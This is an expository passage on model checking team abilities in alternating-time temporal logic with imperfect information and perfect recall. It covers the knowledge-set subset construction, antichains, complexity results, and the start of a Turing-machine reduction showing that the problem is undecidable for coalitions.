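# Model checking team abilities with perfect recall and imperfect information: undecidability and reductions to individual abilities

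## What it means for a team to be able to force an outcome

Model checking is a way of verifying a system by computer. A user describes the system as a mathematical model, usually finite, and writes the property to check as a formula of some logic. An algorithm then determines whether the formula is true in the model. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* (2010), trace the method to work by Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson, Joseph Sifakis and Jean-Pierre Queille in the 1980s, when it proved especially suited to hardware designs.

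When a system has several independent parts, we can ask what some of them can bring about whatever the rest do, a question the early applications did not raise. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the example of a group of robots in a burning house. One might want to verify any of three different properties, namely that the robots can rescue everyone inside, that they know they can, or that they know how to do it.

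The standard language for such properties is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) sets out its best-known form. Its characteristic formula, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ, means that the team, or coalition, C has a way of playing that guarantees γ. Several model checkers, including MCMAS, STV and VITAMIN, handle ATL and its extension with knowledge. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) lists electronic voting protocols, autonomous submarines and smart contracts among the systems verified with these logics.

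No algorithm can decide, for every finite system, whether a team can force its goal when each member sees only part of the system, remembers everything it has seen, and cannot communicate freely with the others. An algorithm can always decide this for a single agent under the same conditions. Both results depend on details of the definitions.

### Game structures and histories

A game structure has a finite set S of states and a finite set of agents, which may be programs, robots or people. It also has these components:

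- for each agent i and state s, a non-empty set d(i, s) of available actions;
- for each agent i, an equivalence relation ∼ᵢ on S, where s ∼ᵢ t means that i observes the same thing in s as in t;
- a transition function o, which takes a state and one action per agent and returns the next state;
- a labelling that records which basic propositions hold in which state.

All agents act simultaneously, and their combined actions uniquely determine the next state. An unpredictable environment is therefore modelled as an extra agent outside the team, often called Nature. If agent i cannot distinguish states s and t, written s ∼ᵢ t, then the same actions must be available to it in both, so d(i, s) = d(i, t). Otherwise, the agent could tell the states apart by checking which actions are available. The agents have perfect information if every ∼ᵢ is the identity relation, and imperfect information if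 some agent cannot distinguish certain states.

A history is a finite sequence of states s₀s₁…sₙ in which each state can follow from the one before. Agent i cannot distinguish two histories, written h ≈ᵢ h′, if they have the same length and i cannot distinguish their states at any position, so that sⱼ ∼ᵢ s′ⱼ for every j. Because the lengths must agree, every agent knows how many steps have passed. Agents have perfect recall in the sense that once two histories look different to an agent, all their continuations look different too.

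### Strategies, outcomes and ability

A strategy for agent i is a function σᵢ from histories to actions available at their last state. It is uniform if h ≈ᵢ h′ implies σᵢ(h) = σᵢ(h′). Only uniform strategies are executable, because an agent cannot act on a difference it does not perceive. A memoryless strategy is a uniform strategy whose action depends only on the current observation. Finite-memory strategies are more general and can be carried out by a machine with finitely many memory states, while perfect recall allows unlimited memory.

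A joint strategy σ_C for a coalition C consists of one uniform strategy for each member. Its outcomes from a state s, written out(s, σ_C), are all the infinite sequences of states that can unfold from s while the members follow σ_C and everyone else does anything at all. Formally, s₀s₁s₂… belongs to out(s, σ_C) if s₀ = s and for every j there is a combination of available actions α such that o(sⱼ, α) = sⱼ₊₁ and αᵢ = σᵢ(s₀…sⱼ) for each i in C. Ability is then:

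s ⊨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ if and only if there is a joint uniform strategy σ_C such that every sequence in out(s, σ_C) satisfies γ.

The goal γ is a temporal formula. X p means that p holds at the next step, F p that p holds now or later, G p that p holds from now on, and p U q that q holds now or later and p holds until then. ATL allows one such operator per ability statement. ATL* extends ATL by allowing any linear-time formula as the goal, such as GF p, which means that p holds infinitely often.

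The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is true when team C has a plan that achieves γ however the other agents respond. When it is false, the other agents may still be unable to prevent γ. In a standard example, two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays put; otherwise it moves one position in the direction of the push. Robot 1 cannot force the carriage to stay put for the next step, because robot 2 may do the opposite of whatever robot 1 does. But robot 2 cannot force it to move, because robot 1 may do the same as robot 2.

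### A plan in common, observations apart

The team chooses a joint strategy once, before play begins, and its members may coordinate that choice as closely as they like. Bulling and Jamroga (2013), in *Comparing variants of strategic ability*, point out that if several joint strategies succeed, the semantics assumes that the members somehow settle on one. Once play begins, each member must act on its own observations, because uniformity constrains each σᵢ by agent i's own relation ≈ᵢ and nothing in the definition combines what the members have seen.

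Jamroga and Dix's *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ₂ᴾ-complete* (2006) uses a small card game to show how this limits a team. The deck holds an ace, a king and a queen. Robots a and b each receive one card and see only their own. Normally the ace beats the king and both beat the queen. The robots then act at the same time: a may exchange its card for the one left in the deck, and b may change the ranking so that the queen beats the ace. The team wins if a ends up with the better card.

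For each of the six possible deals some pair of moves wins, so a team whose members could see each other's cards would never lose. Yet no joint strategy wins on all six. When a holds the queen, it must exchange if b has the king and keep if b has the ace, but a observes the same thing in both cases. The team can win on the other five deals if a keeps an ace and exchanges any other card, while b changes the ranking exactly when it holds the ace. This strategy loses when a holds the queen and b holds the ace, because a exchanges the queen. Robot b knows which card it holds but has no move that would tell a. Agreeing on a strategy beforehand doesn't help, because the cards are dealt afterwards. Team members can communicate in a game structure only if its designer has included an action whose effect the other member observes.

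### The relay: what memory adds

A game with one agent and one hidden bit isolates the effect of memory. It has seven states: start, a0, a1, b0, b1, win and lose.

From start, Nature picks a bit h, and play moves to a0 if h is 0 or a1 if h is 1. At this point, step 1, the agent learns h because it can tell a0 from a1, but it has no decision to make. At step 2, play moves to b0 or b1, again matching h, and the agent must name the bit even though it can't tell b0 from b1. The right answer leads to win and the wrong one to lose, and play then stays in that state forever.

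A memoryless agent has one real choice, at the observation that b0 and b1 share, so it has two strategies: "name 0", which fails when h = 1, and "name 1", which fails when h = 0. An agent with recall can distinguish the histories start·a0·b0 and start·a1·b1 at step 2 because its observations differed at step 1. Its choice can depend on the bit it saw, which gives four strategies: always name 0, always name 1, name the bit seen, or name the other bit. "Name the bit seen" wins whatever Nature does, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win is true at start for an agent with perfect recall and false for one without memory. A machine with two memory states is enough to carry out this winning strategy.

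The ability is lost again if the agent is split into two team members, one who sees h at step 1 and another who never sees h but must name the bit at step 2. Both remember everything, but the two histories look the same to the second member, so it gives the same answer on both and is wrong on one of them.

Memory can also help a team whose members don't communicate. Suppose that in the carriage example robot 1 can tell position 1 from the other two, and robot 2 can tell position 2 from the other two. Bulling and Jamroga consider the goal FG pos₁, which means bringing the carriage to position 1 and keeping it there. No memoryless joint strategy achieves this. With recall, one robot can push for three steps while the other waits. By then each robot has seen the carriage at the position it recognizes and has worked out where the carriage is now, so together they can move it to position 1 and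 stop.

### Winning from the actual state, or from every state that looks like it

The definition of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ above considers only sequences that begin in the actual state s. This is objective ability, meaning that a winning strategy exists and the members could carry it out, though they may be unable to recognise that it wins. Bulling and Jamroga give the example of a garbage-collecting robot that runs a program from its manufacturer.

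Subjective ability requires more. The same joint strategy must win from s and also from every state t that at least one member of C cannot tell from s:

for every t with s ∼ᵢ t for some i in C, every sequence in out(t, σ_C) satisfies γ.

The two readings differ on the relay if play begins at b0 instead of start. "Name 0" wins from b0, so the agent has the objective ability to reach win. But the agent cannot rule out b1, where "name 0" loses, and "name 1" loses from b0. Neither choice wins from both states, so the agent has no subjective ability to reach win. Memory does not help because play has just begun and the agent has nothing to remember.

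One member's doubt can be enough to deny a team the subjective ability. From position 0, the two robots can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever, for instance by never pushing. But positions 0 and 1 look the same to robot 2, and if the carriage is already at 1, the goal has failed before anyone moves. The team therefore has the objective ability but lacks the subjective one. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) includes a stricter, common-knowledge reading, under which the strategy must also work from states reached through chains of doubt, such as a state that robot 1 thinks robot 2 might consider possible.

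The choice between the objective and subjective readings often matters little. According to *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016), the two coincide whenever the team members recognise the starting state and γ contains no further ability statement. The relay at start is such a case. If the members do not recognise the starting state, a new initial state that they do recognise can be added before it. If an outside agent can move from the new state to any of the states the team considers possible, winning from the new state means winning from all of them. If the new state leads only to s, winning from it means winning from s. Below, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ means objective ability unless otherwise qualified.

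### What the check costs

Model checking ATL is easy with perfect information. To find the states where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p holds, the algorithm of Alur and colleagues starts with the set of states where p is true. It then adds every state from which C has a combination of actions that leads into the set whatever the others do, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. It runs in time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. Since the algorithm chooses a good action for each state separately, the strategy it finds is memoryless, so recall adds nothing to what ATL formulas can express about agents with perfect information.

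This procedure fails under imperfect information. If a0 and a1 in the relay also look alike, the agent never sees h. Naming 0 wins from b0 and naming 1 wins from b1, so the algorithm adds both states, then a0 and a1, then start. But no strategy, with or without memory, wins from start. As Bulling and colleagues explain, a choice at one state fixes the choice at every state that looks the same, and a state-by-state search does not account for this.

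A cruder method works for memoryless agents. A memoryless strategy is a finite table with one action per observation, so we can guess a table for each member, delete from the model every transition that the tables exclude, and check whether γ holds on all the remaining paths. Pierre-Yves Schobbens used this method to obtain an upper bound on the complexity. Jamroga and Dix proved that no method has essentially lower complexity, correcting an earlier paper of their own in which they had mishandled negation.

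The core of their argument is a game about a propositional formula. A refuter picks a clause, and a verifier picks a literal in that clause and then declares a truth value for its variable. The verifier cannot distinguish between states that concern the same variable, so a memoryless verifier must give each variable one value throughout and can win only if the formula is satisfiable. The hardness depends on this lack of memory, because a verifier with recall could give the same variable different values for different clauses and would win even on unsatisfiable formulas.

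Alur and colleagues announced in 2002 that the problem is undecidable for teams with perfect recall, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave the first full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, by reducing a question about Turing machines to the problem. They gave the proof for objective ability and stated that the same construction works for subjective ability.

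| Information and memory | Model checking ATL, explicitly listed models | Meaning of the class | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, with or without memory | PTIME-complete | Solvable in time polynomial in the size of model and formula, and among the hardest problems of that kind | Alur and colleagues |
| Imperfect information, no memory | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Solvable in polynomial time with calls to an oracle for an NP problem (one whose solutions are quick to check), and among the hardest of that kind | Jamroga and Dix, with Schobbens's upper bound |
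| Imperfect information, perfect recall | Undecidable for coalitions | No algorithm halts with the right answer on every input | Dima and Ţiplea |

"Explicitly listed" means that the input spells out every state and transition. Practical tools instead read a description in terms of variables, and n yes-or-no variables can represent 2ⁿ states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with such descriptions, the complexity of the memoryless case rises from Δ₂ᵖ to P^NEXP, where the oracle answers problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time.

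For full ATL, checking objective ability and checking subjective ability have the same complexity in either model format. For goals one step ahead, even on explicit models, checking objective ability takes polynomial time, while checking subjective ability is NP-hard for coalitions of three or more. States that one member cannot tell apart may look different to its partners, so a subjective plan has to fix several choices for each partner that all work together.

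Guessing a strategy and checking it does not carry over directly to perfect recall, because there are infinitely many histories and a strategy is therefore an infinite table. Trying out finite tables can confirm that a team can win, but never that it cannot. Having infinitely many strategies does not by itself make the problem undecidable, since a single agent with perfect recall has infinitely many too, and an algorithm can always decide in exponential time whether that agent can win.

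## Checking one agent with full memory

An agent's history can be arbitrarily long, but to plan its next actions the agent only needs its knowledge set, the set of states that play may have reached given everything it has observed. Suppose two different sequences of observations leave the agent unsure between the same three states. Any plan that keeps the system safe after one sequence also keeps it safe after the other, because play continues from one of the same three states. A structure with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so the agent has finitely many knowledge sets to plan for.

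*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) uses this fact to turn a game of imperfect information into one of perfect information. Its method extends a construction for safety goals from *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984).

### The subset construction

The positions of the new game are knowledge sets of agent i, and both players can see them. The construction has four steps:

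1. **Start set.** To check objective ability from state s, begin with K₀ = {s}. To check subjective ability, begin with all the states that i cannot tell from s. Nothing else in the construction changes.
2. **Choice of action.** At a knowledge set K the agent picks an action a. All states in K look the same to the agent, so the same actions are available in each of them.
3. **Successors.** Collect every state that could come next: Post_a(K) = {o(t, α) : t ∈ K and α is a combination of available actions with αᵢ = a}.
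4. **Split by observation.** The agent now observes something, which rules out every successor that looks different. Each observation class O that overlaps Post_a(K) gives one possible next set, K′ = Post_a(K) ∩ O, and the opponent chooses among them.

The construction repeats steps 2 to 4 for each new set until no new sets appear. Each set K contains exactly the final states of the histories that fit the agent's observations and actions. Histories in a game structure record only states, but an agent that follows a fixed strategy can work out its past actions from its past observations.

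The opponent in the new game stands for all the other agents together. Merging them doesn't change whether the agent can win, since its strategy has to succeed whatever they do. Chatterjee and colleagues also show that the opponent needs little memory. If a strategy of the agent can fail, an opponent who looks only at the current state, the agent's current action and the number of steps played can make it fail by steering play along one losing sequence.

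### Why both games give the same answer

For a safety goal G p, the agent wins the new game if every knowledge set it reaches contains only states where p holds. For a reachability goal F p, p may already have held on some of the histories the agent considers possible but not on others, so we add to each state a hidden record of whether p has held yet. This at most doubles the number of states. The agent achieves F p when it reaches a knowledge set in which every state's record is positive. For p U q, the record needs three values: achieved, failed and still open.

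Suppose first that the agent has a memoryless winning strategy τ in the new game, which assigns one action to each knowledge set. In the original game, the agent can update its knowledge set K after every step and play τ(K). This strategy is uniform, because histories that look the same to the agent produce the same knowledge sets. The actual state always belongs to the current knowledge set. So if every set contains only p-states, p holds throughout the actual play, and if every state in some set has a positive record, the actual play has visited a p-state.

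Now suppose the agent has a winning uniform strategy σ in the original game. In the new game, after the sets K₀…Kₙ, it can take the action that σ prescribes for the observations that produced those sets. There is only one such action because σ is uniform. If the agent lost a safety game this way, some set would contain a state where p fails. Because the sets are exact, some history of the original game that follows σ would end in that state, so σ would not be winning.

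For reachability, the contradiction comes from an infinite play. If the agent never reaches a set with only positive records, every set along the way contains a state with a negative record, and that state has a predecessor with a negative record in the previous set. These states form an infinite graph of paths from the start, with finitely many branches at each point, so by König's lemma the graph contains an infinite path. That path is an outcome of σ on which p never holds, which again contradicts the assumption that σ wins. Reif's proof for safety did not need this step because a finite history can show that a safety goal has failed. Chatterjee and colleagues added it to cover every goal that depends only on what the agent observes and does.

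The new game has perfect information, so memoryless strategies are enough to win it when the goal is safety or reachability. The agent therefore needs only one action per knowledge set, even though the strategy obtained this way may depend on the whole sequence of sets. A machine that stores the current knowledge set can carry out the memoryless strategy, so a single agent never needs more than finite memory for these goals.

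### The relay, with and without a view of the bit

In the relay, the agent sees the hidden bit at a0 or a1 and has to name it one step later, when b0 and b1 look the same. Suppose it recognises all the other states. Starting from {start}, the construction produces these sets:

| Knowledge set | Action | Next set | Can the agent force a win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {start} | wait | {a0} or {a1}, as Nature chooses | yes |
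| {a0} | wait | {b0} | yes |
| {a1} | wait | {b1} | yes |
| {b0} | name 0, or name 1 | {win}, or {lose} | yes, by naming 0 |
| {b1} | name 0, or name 1 | {lose}, or {win} | yes, by naming 1 |
| {win} | wait | {win} | already won |
| {lose} | wait | {lose} | no |

Seven states have 127 non-empty subsets, but only eight of these fit within a single observation. The agent reaches all eight except {b0, b1}, because an agent that has seen the bit is never unsure between these two states.

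The standard backward search for perfect-information games now works. It starts with {win}, adds {b0} and {b1}, then {a0} and {a1}, and finally {start}. The resulting strategy is memoryless in the new game, where {b0} and {b1} are different positions. It corresponds to the recall strategy in the original game in which the agent names the bit it saw.

An agent that never sees the bit cannot tell a0 from a1 either. It reaches only five sets: {start}, {a0, a1}, {b0, b1}, {win} and {lose}. At {b0, b1}, naming 0 leads to win from b0 and to lose from b1, so the opponent can choose {lose} as the next set. Naming 1 fails the same way. The backward search adds nothing to {win}, so the algorithm correctly returns that the agent cannot force a win, whereas the search over individual states wrongly returned that it could.

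In this new game, the opponent effectively picks the bit after hearing the answer, whereas in the original game Nature picks it beforehand. This doesn't affect whether the agent can guarantee a win, because a guaranteed strategy has to work for both bits in either game. But it does mean that, as in the carriage example, if the agent cannot guarantee the goal, it does not follow that the other side can prevent it.

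The order of the choices also matters if the agent may choose actions at random. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a game in which the agent can guess again after a wrong guess. No strategy guarantees success, but guessing at random each time succeeds with probability 1. To check for this weaker success with probability 1, they need a different construction, which keeps the actual state alongside the knowledge set. Randomness cannot help an agent satisfy ⟨⟨1⟩⟩γ, which requires every possible outcome to succeed. If a randomised strategy does this, so does any deterministic strategy that always picks one of the actions the randomised strategy might pick.

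### Where the exponential cost comes from

The new game has at most exponentially many positions, and solving a safety or reachability game with perfect information takes time polynomial in its size, so the whole check runs in exponential time. The problem is also EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Chatterjee and colleagues credit the hardness result to Reif and give a full proof. Reif's abstract gives doubly exponential time for a class of "universal" games. We would expect the extra exponential if the positions of those games are described compactly instead of listed explicitly.

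The hardness proof uses an alternating Turing machine, in which two opposing sides choose the steps. If the tape length is limited to a polynomial in the input length, deciding whether the machine accepts is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME. The proof builds a polynomial-size game in which the agent can force a win exactly when the machine accepts.

The difficulty is that a tape has exponentially many possible contents, so a game of polynomial size can't have a separate state for each. Instead, each state stores the machine's control state, the position of its head, and the number and content of one tape cell. The opponent chooses this cell at the start, and the agent never learns which one it is. Play then proceeds as follows:

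- On its own turns, the agent announces the machine's next step, including the symbol under the head and the symbol at the head's next position.
- If either announcement is wrong about the monitored cell, the agent loses immediately.
- On the opponent's turns, the opponent picks a step that fits the announced symbol, and the agent sees which one.
- The agent wins when the machine reaches an accepting control state.

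The agent loses if it misreports a cell that the opponent is monitoring, so a strategy that always wins must report the entire tape correctly. While the agent does this, its knowledge set contains one state for each cell the opponent might be monitoring, and each state records that cell's content. The knowledge set therefore encodes the whole tape. With three tape symbols and m cells, there can be up to 3ᵐ such sets, although the game has only polynomially many states.

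The problem remains hard when the game graph has a simple shape. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017) proves EXPTIME-hardness for reachability games on graphs with entanglement at most 2 and directed path-width at most 3. Both measures describe how intricately a graph's cycles are connected. In the proof, one player writes out a run of the machine symbol by symbol, and the other may secretly memorise a single position once to check it against the next configuration.

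### Antichains

An algorithm can avoid writing out the whole knowledge game by storing only the largest winning knowledge sets. If an agent can win when it considers all the states in K possible, the same plan also wins when it considers only some of them possible, so every non-empty subset of a winning set is also winning. The stored sets form an antichain, a collection in which no set contains another. If the agent can win from 20 lookalike states without knowing which one it is in, one stored set represents 1,048,575 knowledge sets.

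The algorithm works backwards from the goal. Given an antichain q of sets from which the agent can win, it looks for all sets K with the following property:

there is an action a such that, for every observation class O, Post_a(K) ∩ O is contained in some set in q.

For a reachability goal, it adds these sets to q, discards any set contained in another, and repeats until nothing changes. The agent can force the goal from s if {s} is contained in one of the final sets. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as the full subset construction.

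*Alpaga* (2009) presents a tool that applies this method to parity goals, a general form to which every linear-time goal can be reduced. The tool also constructs a winning strategy. Classical algorithms for parity games take complements of sets of positions, but the complement of a collection closed under subsets is usually not closed under subsets. Alpaga avoids taking complements by solving smaller games with modified goals.

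The worst case is still exponential, since an antichain can be exponentially large. The backward search may also compute sets that are unreachable from the start, which a forward construction would avoid. In practice, the savings have tended to outweigh these drawbacks. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games (Long Version)* (2025) reports that antichain methods have generally compared well with alternatives in experiments on several hard verification problems, the first being solving games of imperfect information.

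### When the agent sees almost everything

A knowledge set lies within a single observation class, so the size of these classes limits the number of possible knowledge sets. If no more than two states ever look alike, a structure with n states has at most 1.5n knowledge sets. If up to ten can look alike, it has at most about 102n. The exponential term depends on the size of the largest class, not on the size of the whole system.

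Jamroga and Knapik (2019), in *Some Things are Easier for the Dumb and the Bright Ones*, use this to show that checking a single agent with perfect recall takes polynomial time when a fixed constant limits the size of every observation class. They suggest a central controller that monitors a team of robots, only a fixed number of which are out of contact at any time. Their results for ATL formulas about single agents are:

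| What the agent observes | Perfect recall | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| At most k states look alike, for a fixed k | P-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete, even for k = 2 |
| At most k different observations, for a fixed k ≥ 2 | EXPTIME-complete, even for k = 2 | P-complete |
| Only one observation | in PSPACE | P-complete |

With near-perfect observation, then, the check is easier for an agent with perfect recall than for one without memory, assuming the usual conjectures about these complexity classes. A memoryless agent must make the same choice whenever it sees a given pair of lookalike states, however it got there. Jamroga and Knapik show that such pairs can reproduce the effect of a large observation class. They replace each state in the class with towers of intermediate states, in which the agent must keep repeating its action to avoid a losing state. Pairing states from different towers then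 forces the agent to choose the same action in all the towers.

The pattern reverses for agents that observe very little, where checking is harder with recall than without it. A memoryless agent with k possible observations and m actions has at most mᵏ strategies. For fixed k this number is polynomial, so an algorithm can try them all. Having few observations does not make the problem easier for an agent with recall, because the system can convey a more detailed observation over several steps. Jamroga and Knapik replace each transition with a chain of grey and white states that encodes the original observation class in binary. An agent that remembers the colours can reconstruct the original observation, so two colours are enough to preserve the full EXPTIME difficulty.

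If all states look the same, an agent with perfect memory can only tell how many steps have passed, so its strategy is a fixed sequence of actions. If the agent's knowledge set, the set of states it considers possible, occurs twice on the way to a reachability goal, the agent can leave out the actions in between. In a model with n states, a winning sequence therefore needs at most 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm can guess the actions one at a time while storing only the current set and a step counter. This uses polynomial space, though it may take exponentially many steps.

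### Arbitrary linear-time goals

ATL* allows goals such as "every request is eventually followed by a response, and the system never overheats". Checking these takes doubly exponential time even with perfect information. *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) lists the problem as 2EXPTIME-complete and credits the result to Alur and colleagues. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives the same complexity for agents with perfect recall or finite memory.

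With perfect information, the complexity comes mainly from the length of the goal γ. The algorithm translates γ into a deterministic automaton that tracks progress towards the goal during a play. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of γ. The algorithm then combines the automaton with the game structure to get a perfect-information parity game.

For an agent with imperfect information, the automaton can follow only the agent's observations and actions, and several plays may be consistent with these. If the goal depends on facts the agent cannot observe, tracking the knowledge set alone is not enough. For example, if the goal is that p holds infinitely often, every knowledge set might contain a state where p holds, even though some path through those sets visits such states only finitely often.

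The solution is to build a nondeterministic automaton that detects any play consistent with the observations that violates γ. Its size is exponential in the length of γ. Shmuel Safra's method makes the automaton deterministic but adds a second exponential. The agent wins if it can always prevent the automaton from accepting. The total time is still doubly exponential.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi concluded from similar results that imperfect information "comes at no cost" when specifications are temporal formulas. Chatterjee and colleagues object that this conclusion depends on measuring difficulty by the length of a compact formula, which already takes a lot of computation to process. With an explicit game graph and a simple reachability goal, the problem is PTIME-complete with perfect information and EXPTIME-complete without it.

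### Abilities inside abilities

An ability statement can contain another. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities* (Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici) gives the example of a voter who can make sure that a coercer never has a strategy for punishing the voter exactly when the vote goes the wrong way. The standard method finds all the states where the inner statement is true, marks them with a new proposition, and then checks the outer statement. Checking each ATL statement about a single agent takes exponential time, so the whole check stays within EXPTIME.

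This method assumes that the truth of the inner statement depends only on the current state, which gives odd results under the subjective reading. In the relay, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win is true at the start for the agent that sees the bit. But it is false when evaluated again at b0, because the standard semantics discards the history. So Nature can take away the agent's ability to win just by letting play continue to b0 or b1, even though the agent still remembers the bit and will win.

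To avoid this, Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici study a semantics they call "truly perfect recall", which evaluates inner statements on the whole history. After start·a0·b0, the agent's knowledge set is {b0}, and it can still win. An agent that can keep p true forever always retains that ability in at least one possible next step under this semantics, but may lose it in all of them under the standard subjective semantics.

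The required computation grows sharply because the truth of the inner statement now depends on the agent's knowledge set as well as the current state. Suppose the inner statement is about agent 1 and the outer one is about agent 2. The algorithm then has to track which pairs agent 2 considers possible, where each pair consists of a state and a knowledge set for agent 1. With n states, there can be about 2ⁿ knowledge sets for agent 1 and about 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of such pairs for agent 2. Further nesting can add more exponentials.

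The general problem is therefore nonelementary even when every statement is about a single agent, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds its running time. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici report that the problem is complete for k-fold exponential time when ability statements are nested at most k deep. They derive the lower bound from a temporal logic of knowledge. Under the subjective reading, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(false U φ) is true exactly when agent a knows φ, so ability statements can express any nesting of knowledge.

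None of this affects objective ability. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici prove that in this case the two semantics agree on every ATL* formula, and that checking ATL formulas about single agents remains EXPTIME-complete.

Histories contain states but not actions, so even an agent with truly perfect recall may not know which action it took. This affects what the agent can achieve under the subjective reading. Suppose it can choose between two actions that lead to states it cannot tell apart, and only one of those states leads to a win. The agent can plan to win in two steps, but after the first step it no longer counts as able to win in the next one, because the history does not show which action it took. A modeller can fix this by storing each agent's last action in the state and letting that agent observe it.

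## Why the check fails for two agents: simulating a Turing machine

A single agent's knowledge set contains everything relevant to its next action. A team member must also choose an action that fits the one its partner takes at the same moment, and the partner acts on different observations. Berwanger and Mathew point out in *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) that players in a team, unlike a lone player, need to know about each other's knowledge as well as the state of play.

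Take four histories of the same length, A, B, C and D. Agent 1 cannot tell A from B, agent 2 cannot tell B from C, and agent 1 cannot tell C from D. Suppose the team loses whenever the two agents choose different actions. If agent 1 chooses x in A, it must also choose x in B because its strategy is uniform. Agent 2 must then choose x in B to match, and so also in C. Agent 1 must match agent 2 in C, so it must also choose x in D. The choice in A therefore fixes the choice in D, although neither agent considers D possible when the actual history is A.

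Berwanger and Mathew illustrate this with a series of small games in which two players must always agree on "in" or "out", and "out" wins only in certain states. In the first game, player 2 knows that play has reached such a state but player 1 does not, so they cannot safely choose "out". In the second, both know it, but player 2 cannot be sure that player 1 does. In the third, each knows that both know it, but "out" is still unsafe because of a doubt one level higher. Adding a loop produces games in which the players share this knowledge to any chosen depth and still cannot act on it. These are versions of the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only through messengers who may be captured. However many confirmations they exchange, the sender of the last one does not know whether it arrived.

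Such a chain can carry out a computation. In another construction by Berwanger and Mathew, the observations along a history encode a row of dominoes. In some histories both players see the same row, and in others they see different rows. A history of the second kind exists exactly when player 2's row can lie on top of player 1's, so it links the two rows. A chain of histories from a given top row down to a blank row therefore represents a correct tiling. Deciding whether such a chain exists is PSPACE-complete, even though all its histories have the same length.

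To plan for a team, an algorithm would have to keep track of all the histories linked in this way, and which of them each agent cannot tell apart. Berwanger, Kaiser and Puchala (2011), in *A Perfect-Information Construction for Coordination in Games*, do this by constructing a game of perfect information that the team can win if and only if it can win the original. But the new game may be infinite. In their example, Nature gives each of two players a private bit in every round, which produces 4 linked histories after one round, 16 after two and 64 after three. Berwanger, Kaiser and Puchala note that no procedure can turn every team game into an equivalent finite game of perfect information, because solving the finite game would then decide whether the team can win the original, which is undecidable in general.

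### The machine and the question

Dima and Ţiplea prove undecidability by using a growing chain of histories as the tape of a Turing machine. Such a machine has finitely many control states and an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. Every cell starts with the blank symbol B. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under its head, writes a symbol in its place, moves the head one cell left or right, and enters a new control state. The rule δ(q,a) = (q′,a′,R) means that a machine that reads a in state q writes a′, moves right and enters state q′. The machine halts if it has no rule for the current state and symbol, or if the rule would move the head off the left end of the tape. No algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it halts when started on a blank tape.

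A configuration describes the machine at one moment. We write it as the symbols on the tape, with the control state just before the symbol under the head. In a q₁ B, for example, the first cell holds a, and the head is on the second cell, which is blank. The initial configuration is q₀ B, with all cells further to the right also blank.

For each machine M, Dima and Ţiplea build a finite game structure with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form the team, and agent 3 plays the part of Nature. The proposition ok holds in every state except one, called err. They prove that

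start ⊨ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok if and only if M never halts on a blank tape.

(They write □ for G.) An algorithm that decided every team's ability could therefore also decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

A finite structure cannot have a separate state for each of M's possible configurations. Instead, each state describes a single tape cell, or the gap between two cells, and a configuration is spread over many histories of the same length. The states, renamed here for readability, are:

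- **start** and **start′**, which begin the play;
- **edge** and **edge′**, which stand for the left end of the tape;
- **gen** and **tr**, the two signal states;
- **cell(a)**, a tape cell that holds the symbol a and does not have the head on it;
- **head(q,a)**, a tape cell that holds a and has the head on it, with the machine in state q;
- **sep**, a separator between two cells;
- **pass(q,q′,R)** and **pass(q,q′,L)**, a separator that is passing on a move to the right or left;
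- **err**, the error state.

The proposition p₁ holds only in gen, and p₂ only in tr. Agent 1 observes only whether p₁ holds, agent 2 observes only whether p₂ holds, and agent 3 observes everything. So neither agent 1 nor agent 2 sees the tape symbols, the head, or the other's proposition.

### A chain of branches

Agent 3 has a real choice only in start, gen and tr, where it can go to the next signal state or leave the signals for good. From start, it can leave for start′ or go on to gen. From gen, it can leave for cell(B), a new blank cell, or go on to tr. From tr, it can leave for sep or return to gen. After leaving, it can only idle.

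As long as the team avoids err, the only difference between one play and another is how many signal states agent 3 visits before leaving. Each number gives one branch of play, and each branch represents one piece of the tape:

| Branch | Signal states visited | Signals agent 1 sees | Signals agent 2 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| border | none | 0 | 0 |
| cell 1 | gen | 1 | 0 |
| separator 1 | gen, tr | 1 | 1 |
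| cell 2 | gen, tr, gen | 2 | 1 |
| separator 2 | gen, tr, gen, tr | 2 | 2 |

The table continues in the same way for ever. In general, agent 1 sees i signals in both cell i and separator i, while agent 2 sees i signals in both separator i and cell i + 1. The signals always come at the same times, gen at odd steps and tr at even steps, so each agent's observations amount to the current time and the number of signals it has seen. The branches therefore form this chain, in which ∼₁ and ∼₂ show who cannot tell two neighbours apart:

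border ∼₂ cell 1 ∼₁ separator 1 ∼₂ cell 2 ∼₁ separator 2 ∼₂ …

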